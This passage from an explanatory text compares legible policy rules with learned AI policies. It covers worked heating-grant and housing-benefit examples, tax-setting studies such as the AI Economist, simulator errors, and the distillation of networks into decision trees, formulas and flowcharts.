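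| Poorly insulated only | 10 | +150 | +1,500 |
| Neither | 40 | −50 | −2,000 |

The city currently gives a grant to every household. An AI system trained on these data would learn to refuse only the last group, a policy that yields 3,800. Nobody could read this policy if it were stored in a neural network, so the city looks for a rule it can print.

| Rule: give a grant to | Value | Cost of legibility | Share of benchmark lost | Retained gain |
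|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (existing rule) | 1,800 | 2,000 | 52.6% | 0% |
| Low-income households | 2,300 | 1,500 | 39.5% | 25% |
| Poorly insulated homes | 3,500 | 300 | 7.9% | 85% |
| Households that meet either condition | 3,800 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The insulation rule is much better than the income rule, although each has a single condition. A second condition removes the loss, so here the black box performs no better than a rule that fits in one sentence.

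These results depend on the starting point. If the city currently gave no grants, the existing rule would score zero and the income rule's retained gain would rise from 25% to 61%, although the income rule itself would be the same. The percentage of the benchmark lost depends instead on where the objective's scale begins. If the city added 10,000 to every score, the insulation rule's loss would fall from 7.9% to 2.2%, while its retained gain would still be 85%. This matters for objectives with no natural zero, such as a welfare index.

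The choice of objective matters more. The city has so far treated a euro of benefit as equally valuable whoever receives it. The income rule would outperform the insulation rule once the city gave benefits to low-income households a weight above five. If the city counted only those benefits, the income rule would lose nothing and the insulation rule would lose 13%. The retained gain would then be undefined, because giving everyone a grant would already reach the benchmark.

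Objectives often leave out the cost of running the rule. Suppose everyone applies and inspecting a home's insulation costs 5. The insulation rule requires 100 inspections and is worth 3,000 after paying for them. Under the two-condition rule, low-income households qualify without an inspection, so the city inspects 50 homes and the rule is worth 3,550. The longer rule is cheaper to run, so including inspection costs raises the value of the second condition from 300 to 550.

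### Measuring simplicity

The loss also depends on how simple the rule has to be. For a list of conditions, the easiest measure of simplicity is length. For a decision tree, it can be the depth or the total number of questions. With a tree of depth five, each person answers at most five questions, but the whole tree can contain 31. The depth matters more to an applicant, while an official who has to defend the whole tree will care about the total. For a formula or a tax schedule, the usual measure is the number of parameters.

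Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, derive several of these measures from the observation that people read a model piece by piece. They build each model in small steps. One step might add a question to a tree or change one coefficient in a formula, and the complexity of the model is the number of steps needed to reach it. For each limit ℓ, they then solve

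minimise error(model) subject to steps(model) ≤ ℓ.

The solutions form a curve of the best available trade-offs, which economists call a Pareto front. Nobody can make a model on this curve more accurate without making it more complex. The price of interpretability is the accuracy lost by moving along the curve to a simpler model.

In the heating example, the best values are 1,800 with no conditions, 3,500 with one and 3,800 with two, and a third condition would add nothing. A curve of the best value for each number of conditions is more useful than a single figure for the loss, because the city can see where further conditions stop being worthwhile. CORELS instead applies a penalty, λ, for each rule in a list. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that weighted sums of this kind can miss parts of the curve, so it is safer to search for the best rule of each size separately.

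They also applied their method to average test scores in Californian schools. An existing formula used only the percentage of pupils with subsidised lunches and had an error of 0.122, while the best linear formula had an error of 0.095. In four steps, they added average district income, adjusted the lunch coefficient to allow for it, added the percentage of pupils learning English, and added spending per pupil. The error fell to 0.097, a retained gain of about 93% with four of the ten available variables. Three steps would have kept about 85%. A black box might have done better than the best linear formula, in which case the true retained gain was lower.

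Two rules of the same size can still differ in how easy they are to understand. In a made-up example, Bertsimas and colleagues predict children's ages from their heights and weights. The best formula multiplies height by 2.12 and subtracts 0.94 times weight, with both on a standardised scale. Someone who read only the second part would conclude that heavier children are younger. The researchers therefore also propose a measure that adds up a model's errors after each part is added, which favours models whose first few parts already give roughly right predictions. This is useful in a public rule because many people will remember only its first line.

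### What the AI Economist measured

Zheng and colleagues defined their tax objective as productivity multiplied by equality. Productivity is the total income of all the simulated workers, and equality is a score from 0, when one worker has all the money, to 1, when everyone has the same amount.

The workers and the tax-setter learned at the same time, an arrangement called two-level learning. Training was unstable because each side kept changing the problem the other was trying to solve. For example, the workers could learn to do nothing if taxes were high early in training. The researchers therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then gradually raised the maximum tax rate from 10% to 100%.

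The 16% improvement was over the Saez formula, which sets tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's incomes respond to tax. The US federal schedule and an economy without taxes did worse than the formula. The researchers first estimated the workers' response to tax. In a second version of the study, published in 2022, Zheng and colleagues instead used whichever value made the formula perform best. The AI system's advantage was then 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. Other details had also changed, but an AI system's gain will generally look larger against a poorly tuned alternative.

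The advantage also depended on the objective. On a measure of average wellbeing that gave more weight to poorer workers, the advantage was 8% with four workers and 2% with ten. The Saez formula always scored higher than the US schedule on this measure, but often scored lower on equality multiplied by productivity.

Neither version of the study reports how much welfare is lost by making a tax schedule legible. Every schedule that the researchers compared had the same seven income brackets, so within a single year they were all equally simple, measured by the number of parameters. The AI system's schedules were harder to explain because the rates rose and fell irregularly as income increased, and because the network could change them every year. The researchers say that their results suggest a trade-off between simplicity and welfare, but leave measuring it to future work. They mention in a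 footnote that a tax-setter that calculated rates with a linear formula did significantly worse than the other tax systems, but they give no figures. The formula they print has no constant term, so it may have been unable to produce even a fixed table of rates, which makes its poor result weak evidence against simple rules.

*Large Legislative Models* came closer to measuring the loss. It replaced everything the tax-setter's network could observe with a row of ones and trained the network again. Over three runs, the network performed as well as before. A network that cannot observe the economy cannot respond to it, so the government could publish its tax rates in advance. If the result holds, giving up the yearly response to the economy caused almost no loss in this simulation. But three runs are few, and a real economy changes in ways the simulated one does not.

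The test with human players also used a fixed table. Groups of four people in the United States played a simplified version of the simulation, without trading, for real money. The researchers cut the income thresholds to a third because people earned less than the simulated workers. In 51 games under four tax systems, the AI-designed table did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity. In a separate set of 60 games, it did significantly better than the other three systems on a measure of welfare that favoured poorer players.

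The 16% advantage did not reappear. One possible reason is that the human players behaved differently from the simulated workers, sometimes blocking each other's access to wood and stone. Fixing the rates may also have reduced the gain, since the researchers describe the fixed table as only competitive with the Saez formula even in simulation. No group played under the network itself, so the experiment cannot show how much each factor mattered or how much performance was lost by making the rules legible.

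### A readable rule for a pandemic

The researchers behind *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* chose a readable kind of rule from the start. They simulated the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. Each of the 50 states and Washington, D.C. chose one of ten levels of restrictions, and the federal government chose how much money to pay people. The objective for each government was

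welfare = α × health index + (1 − α) × economic index,

where α is the weight on health. The researchers did not ask anyone what α should be. They inferred it by assuming that each government's actual decisions had been the best possible for its own priorities.

The rule for the states was log-linear, which means that it adds up weighted inputs and converts the totals into probabilities:

probability that state i chooses level j = exp(bᵢⱼ + Σₖ Wₖⱼxₖ) ÷ Z.

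The inputs x include the numbers of people infected and vaccinated. The weight Wₖⱼ determines how strongly input k pushes every state towards level j, bᵢⱼ is state i's baseline tendency towards that level, and Z makes the ten probabilities add up to one. Anyone can see from the weights that more infections made strict levels more likely and more vaccinations made them less likely. The weights also revealed a questionable feature, which is that the rule relaxed restrictions as time passed, regardless of how the pandemic was going. The researchers suggest that a practitioner might limit or remove the time input.

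The rule is easier to inspect than a neural network but not fully legible. With about ten inputs and ten levels, it has around 100 shared weights and another 510 numbers for individual states. A governor could see what pushes restrictions up or down but would need a computer to apply the rule, which gives probabilities rather than an instruction.

In the simulation, federal welfare was 4.7% higher than under governments' actual decisions, and welfare rose in 33 of the 51 jurisdictions. The states gained less than the federal government partly because payouts under the learned rules averaged only $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in reality.

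The study does not compare the log-linear rule with an unrestricted network, so it is unknown how much performance is lost by making the rule legible. The 4.7% improvement over the existing rule is only the numerator of retained gain. The log-linear rule would have kept 94% of the gain if a network had raised welfare by 5%, but less than a quarter if a network had raised it by 20%.

### Tax planners built on language models

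More recent studies have used large language models to set taxes. In most of them, the model proposes tax rates, receives the results from a simulation and proposes new rates. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a small language model set rates for 100 simulated workers. A language model also played the workers, whose incomes and occupations were based on US census data. The resulting schedule kept the seven US tax brackets and raised welfare by 93% over the actual US rates. A grid search over small changes to the tax rates then found a schedule that raised welfare by 114%.

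The gap between the two schedules shows that an AI system's proposal can fall well short of the best available rule. Legibility doesn't explain the gap, because both schedules are tables of seven rates. An authority that used such a proposal as its benchmark would underestimate the performance lost by choosing a legible rule, and could even get a negative figure. The authority should try several search methods and use the highest score that any of them reaches.

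The size of the gain also depends on how the researchers defined welfare. Workers in this experiment lost utility whenever the language model predicted that they would be dissatisfied with their taxes, and a mismatch of one bracket was enough to halve a worker's utility. Part of the 93% gain may therefore come from reducing this simulated dissatisfaction.

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months while a language model kept adjusting the tax rates. On equality times productivity, the language model did about as well as the Saez formula and the US schedule for the first 40 months, and better than both after that. But prices rose by about 8% a year, and the Saez formula controlled inflation better, which the objective did not include. The study compared the changing rates with other tax systems but not with a fixed version of the language model's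 own rates, which would have shown how much the constant adjustment helped.

*Economic World Model* (2026) shows most clearly why the objective matters. In it, a language model tested its tax proposals in a simulator before choosing one. When the objective was welfare, the model raised income tax and made it more progressive. Welfare in the final year rose by 34%, while hours worked fell by 12% and GDP by 11%. When the objective was to build up the pension fund, the model raised the average contribution rate from 9.4% to 17.5%. The fund grew by 87%, and GDP fell by about 2.5%. A finance ministry that cared mainly about GDP would count both results as losses, and might prefer a simpler rule that changed taxes less than the benchmark did.

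### When the simulator is wrong

All these scores come from simulations, and errors in a simulation affect both which rule scores best and the measured loss. A search keeps the highest-scoring rule, even if it scores well only because the simulator or the data are wrong. Complex rules can benefit from more of these errors than simple ones.

Suppose the heating data wrongly show that five of the 40 households in the last group would gain 60 each from a grant. A black box could pick out those five and score 4,100, so the two-condition rule would appear to score 300 less. In reality, each of the five grants would lose 50, so the black box's true score would be 3,550, which is 250 less than the two-condition rule's. If the error arose by chance, the city could probably detect it by scoring both rules on households not used in the search.

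New data do not help if they contain the same error. For example, installers might exaggerate how much energy the improvements save. If the true net benefit for homes that are only poorly insulated were 20 instead of 150, the insulation rule would be worth 2,200 and the income rule 2,300, so the city would have chosen the wrong single condition. To guard against this, the city can work out how large an error would change its choice. Here the income rule becomes better if the benefit falls below 30, so the city should check whether a figure that low is plausible.

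A simulator can also hide a real loss. In the pandemic simulator, infections never crossed state lines. A rule could therefore gain nothing from responding to outbreaks in neighbouring states, and a simpler rule that ignored them would appear to perform just as well. In the AI Economist, simulated workers could not conceal income. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of the AI Economist's tax schedules depends on people responding only in the ways the simulation allows. If real taxpayers could hide income, high tax rates would probably do worse than they did in the simulation.

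Simulators can give conflicting results even on basic questions, such as how taxes affect productivity. In Zheng and colleagues' AI Economist, the economy without taxes always had the highest productivity. In Wang and colleagues' TaxAgent, it had low productivity, although TaxAgent measured productivity as average wealth and the AI Economist measured it as total income. An authority's starting view of what taxes do would therefore depend on which simulator it used.

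The pandemic researchers tested their simulator more thoroughly than most. They fitted it to data from 2020 and checked its predictions for early 2021, where it accounted for 54% of the variation in unemployment and 35% of the variation in deaths. They then varied the effect of restrictions on infections by up to 15% in either direction, and the effect on unemployment by up to 50%. The learned rules still beat governments' actual decisions in most combinations. These tests cover errors in the size of two effects but not effects the simulator leaves out, such as people growing tired of restrictions. The comparison also favoured the learned rules because they were trained on a simulator fitted to the whole of 2020, while governments had to act in March of that year.

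An authority that wants to know how much performance it would lose by requiring a legible rule needs to extend this kind of test. Under each altered setting, it should search again for the best unrestricted rule and the best simple one, and score both alongside the existing rule. This produces a range of losses. If the range runs from 2% to 30%, the authority cannot yet say whether the loss is small, and improving the simulator may be more useful than searching for a better rule.

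## Imitating a learned policy with a decision tree

An authority that has a high-scoring learned policy can try to copy it into a form people can read by training a simpler model to imitate it, which computer scientists call distillation. A decision tree is a common choice because each of its branches translates into a sentence, such as "a household with a low income gets a grant". The authority only has to look up the learned policy's action in any situation, without understanding the policy itself.

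Imitation is quick and often works well on simple problems. But a tree can copy most of the learned policy's actions and still lose most of the policy's performance. A tree that preserves that performance can be too large to read.

### Copying the actions

The authority first runs the learned policy in a simulator or on past cases, and records each situation together with the policy's action. It then fits a tree to these records. The usual fitting algorithm, CART, tries every available question, such as whether a household's income is below €20,000, and picks the one that best separates the recorded actions. It compares questions by the impurity of the groups they create:

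impurity = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²,

where pₖ is the share of a group's records that have action k. The impurity is zero if every record in the group has the same action. CART then looks for the next question within each group, and stops when it reaches a limit on the size of the tree. Each final branch, or leaf, gets the most common action among its records.

This may be enough when cases are separate, as with the heating grants. Copying is harder when a rule acts repeatedly, because each action affects the next situation. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) applies tree imitation to traffic signals, including a simulated corridor of seven intersections in Ingolstadt. If a learned policy for such signals keeps queues short, its records will contain hardly any long queues. When the tree makes a mistake and a queue builds up, it will have learned from almost no examples of clearing one, and it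 will probably make more mistakes.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how much damage this drift can do. Suppose a copy chooses the wrong action in a share ε of the recorded situations, the rule runs for T steps, and the loss at each step is at most 1. The copy's mistakes can then add up to T²ε to the total loss, because a mistake at any step can spoil every remaining step. With a 1% error rate over 50 steps, that is 25, or half of the largest possible loss.

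Their remedy is a loop called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. For a tree, it works as follows:

1. Run the learned policy, record the situations and actions, and fit a tree.
2. Let the tree act in the simulator, and record the situations that it leads to.
3. For each of these situations, look up what the learned policy would have done.
4. Add the new situations and answers to all the earlier records, and fit a new tree.
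5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep whichever tree scores best in fresh tests.

The extra cost is then at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate on the situations collected in the loop and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the learned policy takes over straight afterwards. If u is 2, the main term in the example falls from 25 to 1. The proof assumes that the training problem is convex, so that an algorithm cannot get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. Fitting a decision tree is not convex, so DAgger is still a sensible procedure for trees, but the guarantee does not cover them.

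Ross and colleagues tested the loop on video games, with simple controllers instead of trees. In a kart race, a controller trained only on a human's laps kept falling off the track no matter how many laps it learned from, because the laps were all similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., plain imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled neural networks into about 40,000 small models, including trees, and DAgger again produced better copies than plain imitation.

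The second step of the loop matters even more for rules that change people's behaviour. Simulated workers may work and avoid tax differently under a tree's tax rates than under the network's. An authority would have to let them adapt to the tree's rates before recording what they did.

### High fidelity, low value

DAgger and fidelity both weight all mistakes equally. In the heating-grant example, where the best policy covers households with a low income or poor insulation, the income rule agrees with it on 90% of households and the insulation rule on only 70%. Yet the insulation rule produces a far larger net benefit. The income rule wrongly refuses 10 households whose grants would each have produced a net benefit of 150, while the insulation rule wrongly refuses 30 whose grants would each have produced 10.

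A city that fits a tree in the usual way would choose the wrong rule. If the tree can have only one question, the average impurity is 0.16 after a question about income and 0.34 after one about insulation, so CART splits on income. That rule has 90% fidelity but retains only 25% of the gain, while the insulation rule would retain 85% with 70% fidelity.

The city can calculate the loss directly:

value lost = Σ (how often the situation arises × what the wrong action costs there),

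where the sum covers only the situations in which the tree and the learned policy disagree. This gives 10 × 150 = 1,500 for the income rule and 30 × 10 = 300 for the insulation rule.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, proves a version of this formula for rules that act repeatedly, where the loss from an action includes its later effects. The study also shows that fidelity alone gives only a weak guarantee of performance. In one task, a simulated agent must find a key and open a door. The general bound based on fidelity multiplies the error rate by almost 20,000, so even a copy with 99.9% fidelity could in theory lose about 20 points, although the best possible score was only 0.81. When Garrido-Merchán took the actual stakes into account, the bound typically became about 13,700 times tighter.

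In the same study, a program distilled poorly trained networks into short lists of rules, then edited the lists, keeping only the changes that raised the score. The edited lists agreed with the networks in only about 71% of situations, but they reached the best possible score in 14 of 15 training runs and came very close in the other. The low agreement was an advantage because the lists differed from the networks where the networks were wrong.

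### Weighting mistakes by their cost

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built the stakes into the training of the tree. Their method, VIPER, gives each situation s the weight

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

V(s) is the total future reward from following the learned policy from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total from taking action a in s and following the learned policy after that. The weight is therefore how much reward the worst available action would lose. It is close to zero where the choice hardly matters and large where a mistake would lose a lot of reward.

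VIPER runs the DAgger loop, but resamples the records in proportion to their weights before fitting each tree. In the heating example, the weight is 100 for households with both a low income and poor insulation, 10 for those with only a low income, 150 for those with only poor insulation, and 50 for the rest. Households with only a low income fall from 30% of the records to about 5%, and those with only poor insulation rise from 10% to 26%. CART now correctly splits on insulation first.

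Bastani and colleagues prove that after enough rounds of weighted training, the copy's performance loss is very likely to be at most Tε plus a small term, where ε is now the weighted error. The factor u disappears because the weights already account for how much a mistake matters in each situation. This bound is better when only a few situations are critical and the copy gets those right. But the proof again requires a convex training problem, so it does not cover the trees that VIPER produces, for which the weighting is a heuristic.

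When there are more than two actions, VIPER bases the weight on the worst one, even if the tree would make a milder mistake. For training methods that do not produce Q, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each action. That measures how strongly the network prefers an action, which may differ from how much the choice matters. An authority with a simulator could instead try each action and measure the result. The weights also ignore anything the objective leaves out.

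In tests, the weighting made trees much smaller. To win every point in the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, counting both questions and leaves, while DAgger needed 7,967. But *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) points out that a small tree can waste its few questions on reproducing details of a complicated policy. *SPOT* (2025) calls this problem an imitation gap, because the best small tree may behave quite differently from the best unrestricted policy. Methods that search for a tree without copying a learned policy avoid this gap.

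### How large the trees are

Several recent studies report both the size and the performance of their trees. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) copies networks trained on standard control exercises, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a simulated robot run. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) copies a controller that relieves overloaded power lines by switching connections in the grid. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) copies networks that steer a team of simulated drones towards three targets. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025) deals with home heating.

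None of these trees is a public rule, but the last column of the table judges each one as if it were.

| Task | Size of the tree | Fidelity | Tree's result | Network's result | Could a citizen use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart (Ringer and Tokic) | Up to 1,024 leaves, later cut to 6 | – | 488 before cutting | 500 | Yes, after cutting |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot (Ringer and Tokic) | Up to 1,024 leaves | – | 5,023 | 8,898 | No |
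| Power grid (Dmitruka and Freivalds) | 100 leaves, depth 18 | 78.3% | 5,584 | 4,530 | No, though an engineer could inspect it |
| Five drones (Farooq and Iqbal) | About 1,800 questions per drone, depth 15 | 97.9% | All targets reached in 43.8% of runs | 48.2% | No |
| Heat pump (Van Puyvelde and colleagues) | 3 to 31 questions | – | Near the network's with enough questions | – | Yes, at the smaller sizes |

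On most of Ringer and Tokic's simpler exercises, the trees scored about as well as the networks, and in one moon-landing task the tree did much better. The networks did much better in the two hardest robot tasks. A bigger tree can narrow such a gap. Bastani and colleagues' tree earned 96% of the reward of the weaker HalfCheetah network it copied, but it had 9,757 nodes.

The number of leaves often depends more on the limit the researchers set than on the difficulty of the task. Ringer and Tokic found that the pole-balancing tree kept growing as long as they let it, although six leaves were enough. They reached six by removing rarely used branches, running the tree again after each cut, and keeping the cut only if the reward stayed above a set level. In another version of the moon-landing task, a tree with 32 leaves kept 78% of the network's reward, while one with 121 leaves kept 52%. Scores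 varied so much between runs that chance may explain some of this difference, but an authority should still test every size rather than assume that a larger tree does better.

The heat-pump trees come closest to something a householder could use. They use the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lowest temperature the household finds comfortable. A tree with seven questions about these would fit on a small card. Van Puyvelde and colleagues added each new question where the tree's behaviour differed most from the network's, instead of filling every level. With enough questions, trees built this way earned rewards closer to the network's over a 14-day test than full trees of the same size did.

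The power-grid network was a poor benchmark, like the tax schedule in *LLM Economist*. The tree chose a different action from the network in more than a fifth of situations and earned 23% more reward. It kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 tests, against 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network had not finished learning, and that it sometimes picked a poor action at random, while the tree always picked the same action in a given situation. They also trained the tree only on situations where a line was close to its limit. A better-trained network might have beaten the tree.

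The drone trees show the opposite pattern, imitating the networks closely but performing noticeably worse. The trees and networks disagreed in only 2.1% of situations, but 68% of those disagreements were in situations where at least three other drones were in communication range and coordination was hardest. The trees therefore reached all the targets less often. Only 7% of the disagreements were near a possible collision, and the estimated chance of a collision was almost the same, at 0.3% for the trees and 0.2% for the networks.

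In Kohler and colleagues' larger comparison, small models almost always matched the networks on simple control tasks, but on average did worse on simulated robots and Atari games. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how readable a good copy could be, and no small model solved a game with 180 inputs. These results suggest that an authority can expect imitation to work best when only a few facts about each case matter.

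### Failures and how to detect them

A tree that has drifted agrees with the learned policy on the policy's own records but scores badly when it acts by itself. A tree with a good average score can also fail in rare situations. Bastani and colleagues' 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong scored perfectly in all 50 test games, but a formal check of every possible game showed that it could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. They fixed this by adding one question at the top of the tree, a repair that would have been much harder to make in a neural network. Dmitruka and Freivalds' tree earned a high reward in one test even though it briefly pushed a power line more than 20% over its limit. An authority should therefore examine the worst outcomes as well as the average. It should also check rarely used branches before removing them, because in a benefits rule those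 branches may apply to the people with the most unusual needs.

Researchers may also call a tree interpretable simply because it is a tree. Printed at 50 lines to a page, a tree with 1,024 leaves would take about 20 pages even if each leaf needed only one line. When Kohler and colleagues measured the effort of reading a whole model, they found that a small neural network could take less effort than a large tree. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract the 8 to 15 nodes that matter most for safety. The extract is accurate for the cases it covers, but a citizen whose case falls outside it would learn nothing. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that the number of leaves may not reflect how readable people find a tree, and that only tests with users can determine this.

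Because a decision tree uses thresholds, it can treat similar people very differently. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, copied a network that balances a pendulum into a tree of depth seven. The tree kept the pendulum up in all 50 tests, so its score showed no loss, but it switched rapidly between pushing one way and the other, where the network had made small, smooth corrections. Similarly, if a tree gives a €1,000 grant to households with incomes below €20,000, a household that earns €20 too much loses the whole grant, even if the learned policy reduced it gradually. An authority can find such cases with a method from Bastani and colleagues that calculates the smallest change in a situation that would change the tree's action. The authority can run this calculation for every household in its data and count those that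 a trivial change would affect.

Thresholds are also poorly suited to trade-offs between facts. Suppose a learned policy gives a grant whenever income plus a tenth of savings is below a limit. On a chart of income against savings, this limit is a slanted line, and a tree that tests one fact at a time can only approximate it with steps. Garrido-Merchán proves that the number of steps can grow very fast with the number of facts. Halving the error takes about twice as many steps with two facts and eight times as many with four. The authority can avoid this by calculating the combined figure first and having the tree test that. Farooq and Iqbal raised fidelity from 78.2% to 97.9% by adding inputs they designed, such as the distance to the nearest target. In a public rule, a combined figure helps only if citizens can calculate it themselves.

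A slight change in the data can change a tree. If a few different records change the first question, every later question may change too. *When does Subagging Work?* (2024) traces the idea of this instability to the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 1996 described methods in which small changes in the data can cause large changes in the predictions. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) separates this structural problem from the simpler problem of leaves that rest on too few records. It proves that the structural problem disappears with more data, provided that the tree settles into a stable shape.

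Distillation has an advantage here, because an authority can generate as many records as it likes from the learned policy. But the learned policy also depends on limited data and on chance during training. In Garrido-Merchán's key-and-door task, well-trained networks produced rule lists with the best possible score in all 15 runs, even before editing, while the scores of lists from poorly trained networks varied widely. Training the network properly may therefore improve stability more than adjusting the tree does.

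An authority can check for instability by resampling its original data many times, repeating the whole process for each sample and comparing the resulting trees. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) measures the distance between two trees by matching up their paths, and uses this measure to pick the most stable tree from a collection. Comparing the trees' decisions is also useful, because trees that look different can be equivalent. For example, if a household can qualify for a heating grant by meeting either an income condition or an insulation condition, a tree can test either one first without changing any decision. If the decisions do differ, some people's grants depend on which sample the authority happened to draw. The authority should identify those people and decide their treatment on grounds it can defend.

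## Turning a learned policy into a formula or a short program

A decision tree gives the same answer to everyone in a leaf, so it turns an amount that should change gradually into a series of steps. A formula's output can change gradually, and a short program can combine formulas with conditions. An authority can produce either one by fitting it to imitate a learned policy, as with trees, or by generating many candidates and scoring each on the objective. In the newest methods, a language model writes the candidates.

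### Fitting a formula to sampled outputs

Ordinary regression starts with a formula of a fixed shape, such as a straight line, and adjusts its numbers to fit the data. Symbolic regression also searches for the shape. It combines variables and numbers using a list of permitted operations, such as adding, multiplying or taking the larger of two values. A common method keeps a population of formulas, changes them at random and discards those that score badly. The score to minimise is usually something like

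error + λ × length,

where λ is again the price of complexity.

Suppose a learned policy sets a monthly housing benefit, and the authority samples its output at six incomes. The numbers are invented.

| Monthly income (€) | 0 | 250 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly benefit (€) | 402 | 299 | 201 | 98 | 2 | 0 |

The next table scores four candidates with λ at 1. The length counts every number, variable and operation.

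| Candidate | Length | Average error (€) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 for everyone | 1 | 133.7 | 134.7 |
| 400 − 0.4 × income | 5 | 34.7 | 39.7 |
| The larger of 0 and 400 − 0.4 × income | 7 | 1.3 | 8.3 |
| A polynomial through all six points | 21 | 0 | 21.0 |

The third candidate wins. It is a taper that starts at €400, falls by 40 cents for each euro of income and stops at zero. The straight line would win with λ at 20, although it would charge a household with an income of €1,500 €200. The polynomial, which fits the samples perfectly, would win with λ at 0.05, but it would charge a household with an income of €1,250 about €51 because the authority took no sample there. The authority can catch such errors by running the learned policy on more incomes and testing each formula against the results.

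A tree with five questions could also match all six samples. But if it switched from €299 to €201 at an income of €375, a household that earned €2 more could lose €98 of benefit, compared with 80 cents under the taper. The authority can also prove from the formula that earning more never leaves a household worse off, at least before taxes and other benefits.

As with trees, a close fit does not guarantee good performance, so the authority also has to score the formula on its objective.

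### Searching for short programs

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for short programs that could drive a simulated racing car. They first wrote a sketch, a template that fixes the shape of a program and leaves gaps for the search to fill. Their sketch allowed a program to switch between standard engineering formulas for steering and acceleration. The search had to find the numbers in the formulas and the conditions for switching.

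The researchers trained a neural network to drive and then searched for a program that imitated it. They started with several programs that behaved like the network and kept the one that raced best. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) notes that they then used DAgger, the loop that also improves trees. In each round, they tried programs similar to the current one to find a closer match to the network, and they stopped when the reward no longer improved.

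The measured loss again depends on the objective, even within a single race. On the easier of two tracks, the program took 61.56 seconds per lap and the network took 54.27, so the program was 13% slower. Its reward, which also depended on the car's angle and position, was only 3% lower. On the harder track, the program was 45% slower and its reward was 23% lower.

The programs finished every run on four tracks that the search had not used, while the networks crashed every time. The programs also steered more smoothly. An authority that compared the two only on the training tracks would have missed these advantages.

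Without the sketch, 12 hours of searching found no program that could complete a lap. Verma and colleagues had in effect built into the sketch what engineers already knew about controlling a car. An authority would have to supply similar knowledge, for example that a benefit has a maximum and then tapers. It could also use the sketch to test how much each feature improves performance. When the researchers banned conditions, lap times rose by 0.04 seconds on the easier track but by about six seconds on the harder one.

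Landajuela and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning*, searched for formulas directly. They trained a neural network to write formulas one symbol at a time and scored each formula by how well it controlled the task. The training was "risk-seeking", meaning it rewarded the network for its best formulas instead of its average ones, which makes sense because the user needs only one good formula.

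Some tasks require several actions at once, such as moving each joint of a robot, which makes the number of possible combinations of formulas very large. For these tasks, Landajuela and colleagues started with a trained network that controlled every action and replaced it with formulas one action at a time. Over eight test environments, the formulas had a better average rank and average score than seven methods that produce neural networks, though they may still have performed worse in particular environments.

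### Turning a strategy into a flowchart

Most studies of readable policies don't have anyone use them. In *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (2021), however, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder introduced an algorithm called AI-Interpret and gave its results to people as flowcharts.

The people played an online game in which a monkey climbs a tree by one of six paths. Each path passes hidden rewards, some of them negative, and the player can pay $1 to reveal a reward before choosing a path. A good strategy reveals only the most useful rewards and stops at the right time. The researchers calculated the optimal strategy for several versions of the game, each with more than 16 million possible states. AI-Interpret then simplified the strategy as follows:

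1. Record the strategy's choices, and note which statements from a list of 14,206 are true of each one. An example is "this reward is on the highest level".
2. Group similar choices together.
3. Look for a logical rule, made of statements joined by "and" and "or", that accounts for the recorded choices. The user limits how many statements "and" can join in a row, which was five in the tests.
4. Play the game many times with this rule, and accept it if it earns a large enough share of the optimal strategy's reward. The researchers asked for about 70%.
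5. If no rule passes, discard the group of choices that is hardest to describe and try again.

The researchers tested the algorithm on 12 problems, which combined four versions of the game with three amounts of recorded data. Its rules earned 87.3% of the optimal reward on average, from about 99% in the easiest version to about 70% in the hardest. The older method that AI-Interpret builds on cannot discard difficult choices. It averaged 19.5%, mainly because it found no rule in 73% of its runs.

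If an authority uses AI-Interpret to make a public rule, the choices the method discards may concern people with unusual circumstances, as may the rarely used branches of a decision tree. The authority should check how the simple rule treats these people.

To test the rules on people, the researchers translated three of them into flowcharts by hand and improved the wording after pilot tests. The simplest flowchart told players to reveal rewards at the top of the tree until they found one worth 48, then stop. Each of the first three experiments used a different version of the game and compared players who had a flowchart with players who did not. The table gives each score as a percentage of the optimal strategy's score. The players' scores are medians.

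| Where the rewards vary most | Flowchart followed exactly | Players with the flowchart | Players without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the top of the tree | 98.0% | 92.1% | 83.2% |
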